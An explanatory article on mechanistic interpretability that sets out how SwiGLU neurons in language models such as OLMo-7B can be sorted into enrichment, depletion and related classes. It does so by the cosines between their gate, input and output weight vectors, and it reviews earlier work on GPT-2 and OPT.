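# Classifying SwiGLU neurons from their gate, up and down projection weights

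## How a SwiGLU neuron reads and writes

A SwiGLU neuron is the basic unit of the feed-forward layers in most current large language models, including the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. It has three learned weight vectors. The neuron uses two of them to measure the model's internal state and adds the third back to that state, scaled by an amount that depends on both measurements. All three vectors lie in the same space, so they can be compared directly. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, proposed sorting neurons into six classes by the angles between these vectors. Their proposal belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

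### The residual stream

Language models of this kind are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each position, often several thousand numbers long. The vector starts as a learned embedding of the token and then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward) layer, which works on each position separately.

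Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, which at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output therefore stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, normalization aside. Rotation preserves the angle between two vectors, which is a good reason to describe a neuron by angles rather than by single weights.

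An MLP layer reads x, a copy of the stream that the model has normalized to a standard size. The model adds the layer's output to the original, unnormalized stream, as vLLM's code for OLMo shows. Some models also apply a learned scale to each coordinate during normalization, and one can multiply that scale into the weights that read x. OLMo doesn't need this step because its normalization has no learned parameters, according to Hugging Face.

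### From the layer to the single neuron

In the older, ungated design an MLP layer has two matrices. The first turns x into a longer list of numbers, a fixed non-linear function acts on each number, and the second matrix brings the list back to the width of the stream. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. With ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, a single neuron adds

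ReLU(w_in · x) w_out

to the stream. The dot product w_in · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. It is positive when x points partly along w_in, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when x points partly against w_in.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) added a second reading matrix to this layer. The layer applies a non-linear function to one projection of x and multiplies the result by the other projection. The design comes from the gated linear unit of Dauphin et al. (2017), but SwiGLU replaces its sigmoid with Swish. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048, so that the three matrices had as many parameters in total as the original two.

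After 524,288 training steps on filling in missing text, the ReLU model had a log-perplexity of 1.677 on held-out text (lower is better). Swish without a gate gave 1.683 and SwiGLU 1.636. A version that multiplies two projections without any non-linear function reached 1.648, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication. Each figure comes from a single full run, but the spread between shorter repeat runs was at most about 0.01. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood. The design spread anyway, and Raschka, who writes on model architectures, calls it the default for MLP layers.

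In matrix form, a SwiGLU layer outputs

W_out (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x)),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Multiplying by W_out amounts to summing its columns, each weighted by one entry of the list in the brackets. The output of the layer is thus a plain sum over neurons, and each neuron contributes

Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, uses this per-neuron form because it is easier to reason about than the matrices. The neuron's activation is the number that multiplies w_out. It is computed from two dot products, the gate pre-activation and the input pre-activation.

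The three vectors are easy to find in published model files:

| Vector | Symbol | Location in the weights | Other names for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate vector | w_gate | a row of `gate_proj` | W_gate, w1 |
| Input vector | w_in | a row of `up_proj` | W_in, W_up, w3 |
| Output vector | w_out | a column of `down_proj` | W_out, W_down, w2 |

The projection names are the same across model families. PyTorch's *FeedForward* page uses them for the Llama 2 layer, Microsoft's *MistralMLP.cs* for Mistral, and EasyDeL's *modeling olmo* describes the same gate, up and down projections for OLMo. In Llama 3.1 8B, going by the tutorial *The Feed-Forward Network*, `gate_proj` and `up_proj` each have 14,336 rows of 4,096 numbers, and `down_proj` has the transposed shape. Neuron 500 of a layer is then row 500 of the first two matrices and column 500 of the third. With 32 layers, the model has 458,752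 such neurons. (Shazeer writes x on the left of the matrices, and in that notation rows and columns trade places.)

### Swish and its negative values

Swish multiplies a number by its own sigmoid:

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) found Swish through an automated search over candidate functions and named it. Its formula, z · sigmoid(βz), has an optional constant β. With β = 1, as above, Swish is identical to SiLU, the name most code uses.

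Swish is close to ReLU for inputs far from zero. For example, Swish(5) is about 4.97 and Swish(−5) is about −0.03. The two functions differ more near zero, where Swish(1) is about 0.73 and Swish(−1) is about −0.27, compared with 1 and 0 for ReLU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the function has a minimum of about −0.28 at an input of about −1.28. For more negative inputs, Swish rises towards zero without reaching it.

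So every negative input gives a small negative output. For positive z, the output at −z is e^(−z) times the output at z in magnitude, which is 37% at z = 1 and under 1% at z = 5. Among negative gate pre-activations, only weakly negative ones have a noticeable effect. Interpretability researchers have often ignored this effect and treated Swish as ReLU, though Gerstner and Schütze report neurons in OLMo-7B where the negative outputs matter.

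GELU, the activation function in many older models, has a similar shape with a shallower dip, to about −0.17. Google's Gemma models use it in place of Swish in an otherwise identical gated layer, called GeGLU.

### Four sign combinations

Take a toy stream with two coordinates and a neuron with

w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1), w_out = (0, 2).

The gate vector measures the first coordinate, the input vector measures the second, and the neuron writes to the second. Each pre-activation can be positive or negative, which leaves four cases:

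| x | Gate pre-activation | Swish of it | Input pre-activation | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | (0, 1.46) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | −0.73 | (0, −1.46) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 | (0, −0.54) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 | (0, 0.54) |

While the gate pre-activation is positive, the neuron pushes the second coordinate further from zero. When the pre-activation is −1, the neuron pulls the second coordinate back towards zero, with a bit more than a third of the force it has at +1. The size of the neuron's output is about 0.07 when the first coordinate is −5 and about 9.9 when it is +5. The same weights therefore strengthen a direction on some inputs and weaken it on others. Any label based on the weights alone has to treat one of these behaviours as typical, and the natural choice is the behaviour with a positive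 gate, where the large activations occur.

An ungated neuron has only one reading vector. With w_in and w_out from the example and a ReLU activation, it adds (0, 2) when the second coordinate is 1 and nothing when it is −1, regardless of the first coordinate. With GELU, it adds about (0, 1.68) and (0, −0.32) for the same inputs. A ReLU neuron can never subtract w_out and a GELU neuron can subtract only a small multiple of it, whereas a SwiGLU neuron can write large multiples of w_out with either sign.

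How often each of the four sign combinations occurs depends on the text and on the angle between the two reading vectors. If w_in were a positive multiple of w_gate, the two pre-activations would always share a sign and the activation could never be negative. When the reading vectors are perpendicular, as in the toy neuron, the weights allow all four combinations.

Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out does not change what the neuron does, because the two minus signs cancel. The flip also preserves the sign of the cosine between w_in and w_out, so that sign is a real property of the neuron. But it reverses the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out, so that sign carries no information on its own. Gerstner and Schütze therefore use the absolute value of the gate-output cosine when they define their classes.

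### Cosine similarity

The standard measure of the angle between two vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions). In the toy neuron, cos(w_in, w_out) is 1, although the dot product is 2, and both cosines that involve the gate vector are 0. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016. A cosine of 0.5 between two weight vectors is therefore far larger than independent random directions would typically give.

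Dividing out the lengths of w_in and w_out loses only the neuron's overall strength. Doubling one vector and halving the other leaves the neuron unchanged, so only the product of their lengths matters. The length of w_gate also affects the shape of the gate, because Swish is not linear. Lengthening w_gate has the same effect as raising β in Ramachandran and colleagues' Swish formula, up to a constant factor. A very long gate vector makes the gate behave like ReLU, with a sharp switch at zero, while a very short one makes it nearly linear, so positive and negative gate values count almost equally. Two neurons with identical cosines can therefore have quite different gates.

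### Reading a vector by its tokens

Cosines between a neuron's own vectors describe how its reading relates to its writing, but not what the neuron is about. To learn that, researchers compare the vectors with the unembedding matrix, W_U. Each token in the vocabulary has a column in W_U, and the dot product of that column with the final, normalized residual stream is the token's score, or logit. The model converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

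Since the residual stream is a sum, the neuron's output directly adds a term to each token's score. Ignoring the final normalization, this term is the activation times w_out · u, where u is the token's unembedding column. To interpret w_out, one can rank all tokens by their similarity to it and look at both ends of the list. A positive activation promotes the tokens at the top, and a negative one promotes those at the bottom. For one neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B, for example, the top tokens are forms of "review".

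The same ranking works for the reading vectors, but there a high-ranking token is a prediction that would make the pre-activation large if it were already present in the stream. This interpretation assumes that the stream at that depth holds something like a provisional guess at the next token, which is more plausible late in the model than early. For early layers, Gerstner and Schütze sometimes used the input embeddings instead of the unembedding. The two can give different lists, and Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting one matrix to be the inverse of the other. A token list also leaves out any indirect effect, where a later layer reads what the neuron wrote and responds to it.

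The similarity between two reading vectors doesn't always match the similarity between the concepts they represent. Gerstner and Schütze found nearly perpendicular reading vectors that represent much the same concept, and closely aligned ones that represent related but distinct concepts.

### What the weights might settle

The usual way to study a neuron is to run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate it most. Gerstner and Schütze needed about 25 hours on one GPU to do this for all neurons in OLMo-7B over roughly 20 million tokens. The result depends on the text, and a neuron that responds to something rare may have few passages that activate it.

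Computing the three cosines took less than a minute per model and required no text. It also gives values for every neuron (352,256 in OLMo-7B), including those nobody would have picked out as interesting. However, the cosines contain no information about which inputs a neuron receives, and the toy neuron shows how much can depend on those inputs. This leaves open how much of a neuron's role its three vectors determine on their own.

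## Earlier measurements on GPT-2 and other ungated models

The idea of comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes predates the gated taxonomy. Gerstner and Schütze trace it to a remark that negative cosines between input and output weights "may also be mechanisms for conditionally deleting information", citing footnote 7 of *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). That footnote is about how much different features matter, so the citation seems to be a mistake. The remark probably comes from the 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues, which treats the dimensions of the residual stream as memory that all layers share.

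Deletion would be useful because this memory is small. GPT-2 medium, for example, has 1,024 dimensions in its stream and 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers. A model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions are only nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models* calls this superposition and demonstrates it in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. A feature that no later layer uses still causes interference, so clearing it could help the model.

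*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a case of such clearing in a four-layer transformer. An attention head in the first layer writes to the residual stream, and later components read its output and write the negative of it. Interpreting a component by the tokens it promotes can therefore be misleading, because its direct effect on the logits can look large even though a later component cancels it.

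### One cosine for an ungated neuron

An ungated neuron adds a · w_out to the stream, with the activation

a = σ(w_in · x + b).

Here σ is ReLU or GELU, and b is a learned bias, which many older models include. The neuron has only two weight vectors, w_in and w_out. If we ignore rotations of the whole space, their lengths and the angle between them describe them fully. The lengths affect how strongly the neuron responds and writes, so the cosine of the angle captures everything about how the two directions relate. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, which form three angles, so it needs more than one cosine.

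The cosine also has a simple meaning. When the neuron writes, the component of the stream along w_in changes by

a · ‖w_out‖ · cos(w_in, w_out).

With ReLU, a is never negative, so the change always has the sign of the cosine. A neuron with a positive cosine adds to the direction it detects, and one with a negative cosine subtracts from it. If the cosine is near zero, the neuron leaves that direction nearly unchanged and writes to a different one. Gerstner and Schütze base their classes for gated neurons on these three cases.

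GELU's shallow dip below zero complicates this only slightly. Suppose w_in and w_out have length 1 and point in opposite directions, with no bias. If the component along w_in is 3, the activation is almost 3 and the neuron removes nearly all of the component. If the component is −0.75, the activation is −0.17 and the neuron moves the component to −0.58. The second effect has the opposite sign but is small, so one can read the cosine as describing what the neuron does when it is clearly active. This reading doesn't work for SwiGLU neurons, because they can be strongly active with either sign.

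### Cosines in GPT-2 and Pythia

The most detailed measurements on ungated models come from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Their main aim was to find universal neurons, meaning neurons that activate on the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. They used replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with five seeds for each size, and added Pythia-160M, a small open model. The input-output cosine was one of several statistics they computed along the way. (The same paper defines roles such as suppression neurons from the output vector, a separate way of sorting neurons.)

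They compared the cosine with activation frequency in one model of each kind. All three use GELU or a close approximation to it:

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Stream dimensions | Typical cosine of two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 768 | ±0.036 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 1,024 | ±0.031 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 768 | ±0.036 |

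Some preparation of the weights comes before the cosine. These models normalize the stream with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, rescales the result, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned offset. Gurnee and colleagues folded γ into the reading vector and the offset into the bias. They then subtracted from each reading vector the mean of its own entries. This has no effect on the model, because the normalized stream has mean zero and a constant added to every entry of w_in can't change the dot product. They centered the output vectors as well, since every later LayerNorm removes the mean anyway. In symbols, the two vectors become

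w_in′ = γ ⊙ w_in − mean(γ ⊙ w_in),

w_out′ = w_out − mean(w_out),

and the cosine is cos(w_in′, w_out′). Without these steps, two vectors could look similar because of a shared constant that the model never uses.

The resulting cosines vary widely but don't exceed roughly 0.8 in absolute value. That is about 25 times the typical random value in GPT-2 medium, so chance can't account for the neurons near the limit. But at a cosine of −0.8, the vectors are about 143 degrees apart, and the component of w_out perpendicular to w_in still has 60% of the length of w_out. Even the most strongly opposed neurons therefore write a good deal that doesn't cancel what they read. Gurnee and colleagues found the limit noteworthy but didn't explain it.

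Gurnee and colleagues were more surprised by a second pattern, a strong relationship between the cosine of a neuron's input and output vectors and its activation frequency, the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. They measured frequency on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. Almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency had input and output vectors in nearly opposite directions. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network, roughly the first three layers of the 12-layer models and the first six of GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the cosines layer by layer for GPT-2 medium, but they discuss where strongly negative cosines occur only for this group.

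These neurons are active nearly all the time, so "eraser" and "conditional deletion" describe them poorly. Deleting a feature only when it appears would take a neuron that is usually inactive. For large positive inputs, GELU returns almost exactly its input, so a neuron that is nearly always active is close to linear and dampens a direction on every token. Suppose the reading vector w_in has length 1, the bias is 2, and w_out = −0.5 w_in. If the component along w_in is 1 on one token and 3 on another, the activations are about 3 and 5, and the neuron subtracts about 1.5 and 2.5. The new components are about −0.5 and 0.5. The gap between the two tokens has shrunk from 2 to about 1, and both values have moved by an amount that depends on the bias, though other terms in the layer can cancel a constant shift.

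Most universal neurons in these models are usually silent. By the paper's criterion, 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small are universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, a high input-output cosine for their layer, and a strongly negative bias, which makes them activate rarely. Most neurons that activate very frequently are not universal.

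Gurnee and colleagues listed the relation between cosine and frequency under "Additional Mysteries", among results they did not fully understand. The correlation has several possible explanations. The most frequently active neurons cluster in early layers, so part of the relation could reflect depth rather than frequency. However, depth can't explain the high cosines of the universal neurons, because those neurons were compared with others in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues also did not test how removing the opposed neurons would affect the model.

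### Erase and preserve neurons

Kearney (2023) had used the same quantity for a different purpose in an MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*. Kearney wanted to know which neurons communicate with each other. If one neuron writes along a direction that a later neuron reads, the first could be passing information to the second. Kearney therefore computed the cosine between every output vector and every input vector in GPT-2 Medium and in GPT-J, a larger ungated model.

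Most layers' output vectors matched the input vectors of their own layer best, though Kearney had expected the best matches to be in the next few layers, with weaker ones further on. A neuron can't send anything to another neuron in its own layer, because all of them read the stream before any of them writes to it. Kearney then found that many neurons had output vectors aligned with their own input vectors. He called a neuron that writes in the direction it reads a preserve neuron, and one that writes in the opposite direction an erase neuron.

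His plots show, for each output vector, the best match among all the input vectors of a layer. Picking the best of thousands raises the score even for random vectors. With 4,096 random candidates in 1,024 dimensions, the best cosine would average about 0.11. This doesn't undermine the main result, since the next layer has just as many candidates and its matches were clearly weaker.

Kearney proposed that both kinds of neuron exist because the residual stream has limited space. He thought that erase neurons free space by removing information that is no longer useful, and that preserve neurons enlarge a feature to protect it from interference by other neurons. To check this, he sampled a few neurons of each kind from layer 1 of GPT-2, where they seemed most common, and ran the model on the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text.

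For the erase neurons, he measured the stream along the neuron's input vector before the MLP layer, and again after adding only that neuron's output. The values became less spread out, moved closer to zero, and correlated much less with the original values. The weights nearly guarantee the narrower spread, because a neuron that responds more strongly to larger values and writes against them will compress them unless it overshoots. The loss of correlation is better evidence, since it requires the neuron's output to be about the right size to cancel the original value.

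Kearney then measured the output of the whole MLP layer along the same direction. With the erase neuron in place, this output was only somewhat correlated with the layer's input, but without the neuron the correlation rose substantially. He took this as a sign that a single neuron is responsible for much of the removal of old information. But it also means that the rest of the layer was writing more of the direction wherever it was already present, and the erase neuron was offsetting that. Some erase neurons may therefore counteract their own layer's output as much as they remove the output of earlier layers.

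The preserve neurons instead stretched the values along their input vectors, often into two separate groups, which Kearney thought might correspond to a feature being present or absent. The layer's output was highly correlated with its input along a preserve neuron's input vector, but without the neuron the correlation vanished or turned negative, as one would expect if the neuron protects a feature from the layer's other neurons.

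These tests cover a handful of neurons in one layer. Kearney didn't report how many neurons of each kind the two models contain, or test whether the models' predictions depend on them. The evidence for the alignment is stronger, because the comparison of weights covered every neuron in both models.

### Token detectors that suppress their own token

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) addresses the same question using activations from OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero, and Voita et al. recorded only whether each neuron was active. In the first half of the network, they looked for token detectors, neurons that activate if and only if the current token is one of a small set.

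A neuron counted as a token detector only if between one and five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. A token counted as detected only if the neuron was active on at least 95% of its occurrences, and the detected tokens together still had to cover 95% of the activations. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. They are a small share of the network, which has more than 35,000 neurons in a layer, but together they detect over 10,000 different tokens. Most respond to variants of one word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms.

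Voita and colleagues then ranked the vocabulary by each detector's output vector and looked at the bottom of the list as well as the top. Earlier work had mostly ignored the bottom. For example, one neuron in layer 5 of the largest model detects forms of "weather". It promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and suppresses "weather". Over 80% of the token detectors write against the tokens that trigger them, compared with about half expected for random output vectors. The triggering tokens are not always at the very bottom of the list.

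The proposed explanation is that the stream first represents the current token but must eventually represent a prediction of the next one. Researchers had assumed that later additions simply outweigh the information about the current token. The OPT results suggest that the model also actively removes this information, using the same vectors that promote likely next tokens. Voita and colleagues believed this was the first example of a mechanism specialized in removing information from the stream, though Kearney had made a similar claim for his erase neurons three months earlier.

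A token detector of this kind need not have a negative input-output cosine. Voita and colleagues compared the output vector with token vectors, not with the neuron's input vector. The input vector could detect "weather" using a direction other than the one for "weather" in the vocabulary projection, such as one that separates it from similar words. The neuron would then suppress its trigger even though its input and output vectors were nearly perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze raise the same point and leave open whether these detectors would count as depletion neurons by their weights.

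The OPT detectors also differ from the strongly opposed neurons in GPT-2 in how often they are active. Both appear early in the network, but the detectors are inactive on almost all tokens, while the GPT-2 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues singled out are active on most of them. The detectors therefore fit the idea of conditional deletion much better. Gerstner and Schütze still treat both findings as evidence that ungated models write against their inputs mainly in early layers. This order is largely reversed in the gated models they measured.

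## How three cosines define six classes

For an ungated neuron, the cosine between the input and output vectors separates three cases. The output vector can point in the same direction as the input vector, in the opposite direction, or at a right angle to it. A SwiGLU neuron also has a gate vector, which may or may not be aligned with the output vector. Combining the three input cases with the two gate cases gives the six classes of Gerstner and Schütze. The gate vector adds only two cases because the neuron's formula has a sign symmetry.

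### Which signs carry information

Reversing both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's behavior unchanged, so nothing in training favors one version over the other. The reversal changes the signs of both cos(w_gate, w_in) and cos(w_gate, w_out). Reversing w_gate does alter the neuron's behavior, because it changes the size of the activation. For example, Swish(2) is 1.76, while Swish(−2) is −0.24. Reversing another vector as well can't undo this change in size.

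Both versions of neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B (neuron 9634 in layer 31, counting from zero) appear in published papers. In the 2025 taxonomy paper, its gate-input cosine is −0.7164 and its activations range from −3.48 to 5.12. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze describe its gate and input vectors as highly similar, and its activations range from −5.12 to 3.48. The input and output vectors evidently changed sign between the two papers.

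The two gate cosines change sign together, so the sign of their product stays the same. This sign carries some information, although it isn't used to define the six classes. When the gate is open and the input pre-activation has the same sign as cos(w_gate, w_in), the neuron writes along its gate direction if the product is positive and against it if the product is negative.

### The six classes

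Gerstner and Schütze count two vectors as aligned when the absolute value of their cosine is above 0.5, which means the angle between them is less than 60 degrees or more than 120. The examples in the table use three hypothetical perpendicular directions in the stream that represent food, questions and travel.

| Class | cos(w_gate, w_out), ignoring sign | cos(w_in, w_out) | Example: gate, input, output | Effect while the gate is open |
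|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | food, food, food | adds food where food is present |
| Conditional enrichment | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | question, food, food | in questions, pushes the food component away from zero |
| Depletion | above 0.5 | below −0.5 | food, food, minus food | removes food where food is present |
| Conditional depletion | below 0.5 | below −0.5 | question, food, minus food | in questions, pulls the food component towards zero |
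| Proportional change | above 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | food, question, food | where food is present, adds food in proportion to the question component, or removes it if that component is negative |
| Orthogonal output | below 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | food, question, travel | adds travel where food and question are both present |

Conditional and unconditional neurons also differ in how their output grows. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the food component is t. The enrichment neuron adds t · Swish(t), which is 0.73 at t = 1 and 3.52 at t = 2 but only 0.27 at t = −1, so it responds mostly to positive t. The conditional enrichment neuron adds Swish(g) · t, where g is the gate pre-activation, so when the gate is open it amplifies positive and negative t equally.

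The third cosine, between the two reading vectors, decides whether a neuron is typical. With perfect alignment the other two cosines would often fix it. If the output vector is parallel to both reading vectors, they are parallel to each other. If it is parallel to one and perpendicular to the other, they are perpendicular. Angles of up to 60 degrees break this rule, and a neuron is atypical when cos(w_gate, w_in) is on the unexpected side of 0.5, ignoring sign. An atypical enrichment neuron could have

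w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1), w_out = (1, 1).

The output vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each reading vector, though the reading vectors are perpendicular to each other. It is the sum of (0, 1), which alone would make a conditional enrichment neuron, and (1, 0), which alone would make a proportional change neuron. The word "enrichment" therefore describes only the neuron's effect along its input direction. Along the gate direction, the neuron adds or subtracts depending on the sign of the input pre-activation. Changing w_out to (1, −1) gives an atypical depletion neuron, whose effect along the gate direction also depends on that sign.

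In the conditional classes, a neuron is atypical if its reading vectors are aligned. For example, if w_in points at 0 degrees in a plane, w_out at 50 and w_gate at −50, then w_in has a cosine of 0.64 with each of the other two vectors, and the cosine between those two is −0.17. This neuron is classed as atypical conditional enrichment. Swapping w_in and w_gate gives atypical proportional change. Orthogonal output has no atypical variant, because two vectors perpendicular to a third can be at any angle to each other. The scheme therefore has eleven labels.

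### How the cosines limit each other

The three cosines can't take arbitrary values. Let a = cos(w_gate, w_in), b = cos(w_gate, w_out) and c = cos(w_in, w_out). Then

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0.

This is a standard result. If we scale the three vectors to length 1, the left side is the squared volume of the slanted box they span, which can't be negative. It is zero when the vectors lie in one plane.

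When the reading vectors are perpendicular, a is 0 and the condition becomes b² + c² ≤ 1. Gerstner and Schütze point out that such neurons must lie inside the unit disk in a plot of b against c. For example, if the cosine between such a neuron's output and input vectors is 0.9, the cosine between its output and gate vectors can be at most 0.44.

The inequality also restricts the signs of cosines beyond the cutoff, by a calculation not taken from the paper. Suppose a, b and c all have absolute value 0.5 and their product is negative. The left side is then 1 − 0.25 − 0.75 = 0, and any increase in their absolute values makes it negative. When all three cosines are beyond the cutoff, their product must therefore be positive. For example, a typical enrichment neuron can't have reading vectors whose cosines with its output vector are both above 0.5 but whose cosine with each other is below −0.5.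 A lower cutoff would allow such sign combinations, so 0.5 has a geometric advantage, though that may not be why it was chosen.

Dividing the left side by 1 − a² gives the share of w_out's squared length that lies outside the plane of the two reading vectors. The rest lies inside the plane, and this part can be large even for an orthogonal output neuron. Suppose w_out points at 0 degrees, w_gate at 61 and w_in at −61. Both cosines with the output are 0.48, so the neuron counts as orthogonal output even though w_out lies entirely in that plane. If x has a component of 2 along w_out and nothing else, both pre-activations are 0.97 and the neuron enriches that direction by adding 0.68 to it.

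This extreme case needs reading vectors that are 122 degrees apart. With perpendicular reading vectors, up to half of an orthogonal output neuron's squared length can lie in the plane. A neuron just past the cutoff for conditional enrichment may have only a quarter of its squared length there.

### Six neurons from OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze studied one neuron from each class in detail and published its cosines. The last column below follows from the formula above.

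| Neuron | a: gate and input | b: gate and output | c: input and output | Class | Share of w_out in the reading plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | 0.5290 | 0.5048 | 0.7060 | Enrichment | 52% |
| 28.9766 | 0.4764 | 0.4119 | 0.5982 | Conditional enrichment | 38% |
| 31.9634 | −0.7164 | 0.7218 | −0.8542 | Depletion | 75% |
| 29.10900 | 0.4988 | −0.4992 | −0.5775 | Conditional depletion | 39% |
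| 30.10972 | −0.4543 | 0.5814 | −0.4182 | Proportional change | 37% |
| 29.4180 | −0.0272 | −0.4057 | 0.0669 | Orthogonal output | 17% |

Neuron 28.4737 has c above 0.5, so its class is either enrichment or conditional enrichment. Because b is also above 0.5, the class is enrichment, and the value of a makes it typical. If b were 0.005 lower, the neuron would count as atypical conditional enrichment.

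Neuron 29.10900 is even closer to a cutoff. Its c is below −0.5, but its b is −0.4992, which misses the cutoff for depletion by 0.0008. Its gate and output vectors are about 119.95 degrees apart, and depletion starts at 120. Even if b passed the cutoff, the neuron would be an atypical depletion neuron, because its a also misses the cutoff, by 0.0012. A minor choice in preparing the weights could change the label. For example, OLMo's normalization also subtracts the mean, so one could center the vectors as Gurnee and colleagues did for GPT-2. If w_gate and w_out each had a cosine of 0.03 with the direction whose entries are all equal, centering both would move b to about −0.5005, past the cutoff.

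Neurons 29.10900 and 30.10972 show the same weakness. If we flip the signs of both w_in and w_out in 30.10972, its behavior doesn't change, but its cosines become 0.4543, −0.5814 and −0.4182. These have the same signs as the cosines of 29.10900 and differ from them by at most 0.16. The two neurons have rather similar geometry, but one is classed as conditional depletion and the other as proportional change.

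Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons for their clear token readings, from a group whose output vectors strongly favor or suppress particular tokens, so they may not be the most typical members of their classes. Only neuron 31.9634 has all three cosines well past the cutoff. Gerstner and Schütze call the threshold between conditional and unconditional classes somewhat arbitrary. A label alone doesn't show how close a neuron is to the boundary, so it makes sense to report the three cosines with it.

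### What a cosine of 0.5 means

The cosine between two random directions in OLMo-7B's residual stream has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64, so the cutoff of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero. If the weights were random, essentially every neuron would have orthogonal output. A much lower cutoff would be enough to rule out chance in this sense. With three cosines per neuron, random weights would produce, on average, less than one value beyond ±0.08 across all neurons in the model.

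The cutoff of 0.5 therefore sets a minimum size for the alignment. At a cosine of 0.5, a quarter of w_out's squared length lies along the reading vector and the rest is perpendicular to it. A neuron below the cutoff can still be far from random. For example, neuron 29.4180, the orthogonal output example, has a gate-output cosine 26 standard deviations from zero.

Random directions are also a weak baseline because real weights may share a preferred direction. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that MLP neurons in Phi-2 and Pythia, both ungated, have operating points set relative to the normalized stream's average direction, which stays the same across texts. Removing or amplifying the stream's component along this direction changed how readily neurons fired, far more than changes of the same size along control directions did. If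 many neurons read this direction, their reading vectors share a component that has little to do with what each neuron writes.

A shared direction can produce fairly large cosines even between vectors from different neurons. Suppose every input vector in a layer has a cosine of 0.4 or −0.4 with some common direction, and every output vector has a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3 with it. If the vectors are otherwise unrelated, any input vector and any output vector have a cosine of about 0.12 or −0.12. That is more than seven standard deviations from the mean for random directions, but the shared direction alone explains it, so finding such a cosine within one neuron reveals nothing specific to that neuron.

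A neuron's cosine can be compared with those of many mismatched pairs, each combining the input vector of one neuron with the output vector of another in the same layer. This tests whether the neuron's own vectors are more aligned than vectors from that layer usually are. A layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons, which allows about 121 million mismatched pairs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how models respond to the removal of components, uses a similar baseline. It measures the cosine between what one component writes and what a later one reads, then compares it with the values for 2,000 random readers in the same layer.

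*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) instead shuffles all the output vectors of a layer at once. Every vector keeps its length and direction, so any difference between the trained and shuffled layers must come from the pairing. According to Oh and colleagues, Gerstner and colleagues adopted mismatched pairs for gated neurons in 2026.

In gated layers, the sign symmetry complicates this baseline. Reversing both w_in and w_out in one neuron leaves its output unchanged but reverses the sign of every mismatched input-output cosine involving that neuron, so only the absolute values of these cosines are meaningful unless one first fixes a sign convention. Mismatched vectors can also be related, because two neurons in a layer may work on the same feature. The baseline can show that an alignment is specific to a neuron's own pair of vectors, but not how large the alignment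 must be to count as enrichment or depletion.

### The normalization gain

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied GPT-2's reading vectors by the normalization's learned gain, γ, before computing cosines. This step, called folding the gain, also matters for gated models, where γ ⊙ w_in and γ ⊙ w_gate replace the raw reading vectors. The output vector w_out stays unchanged because the neuron writes directly to the residual stream, where no gain applies.

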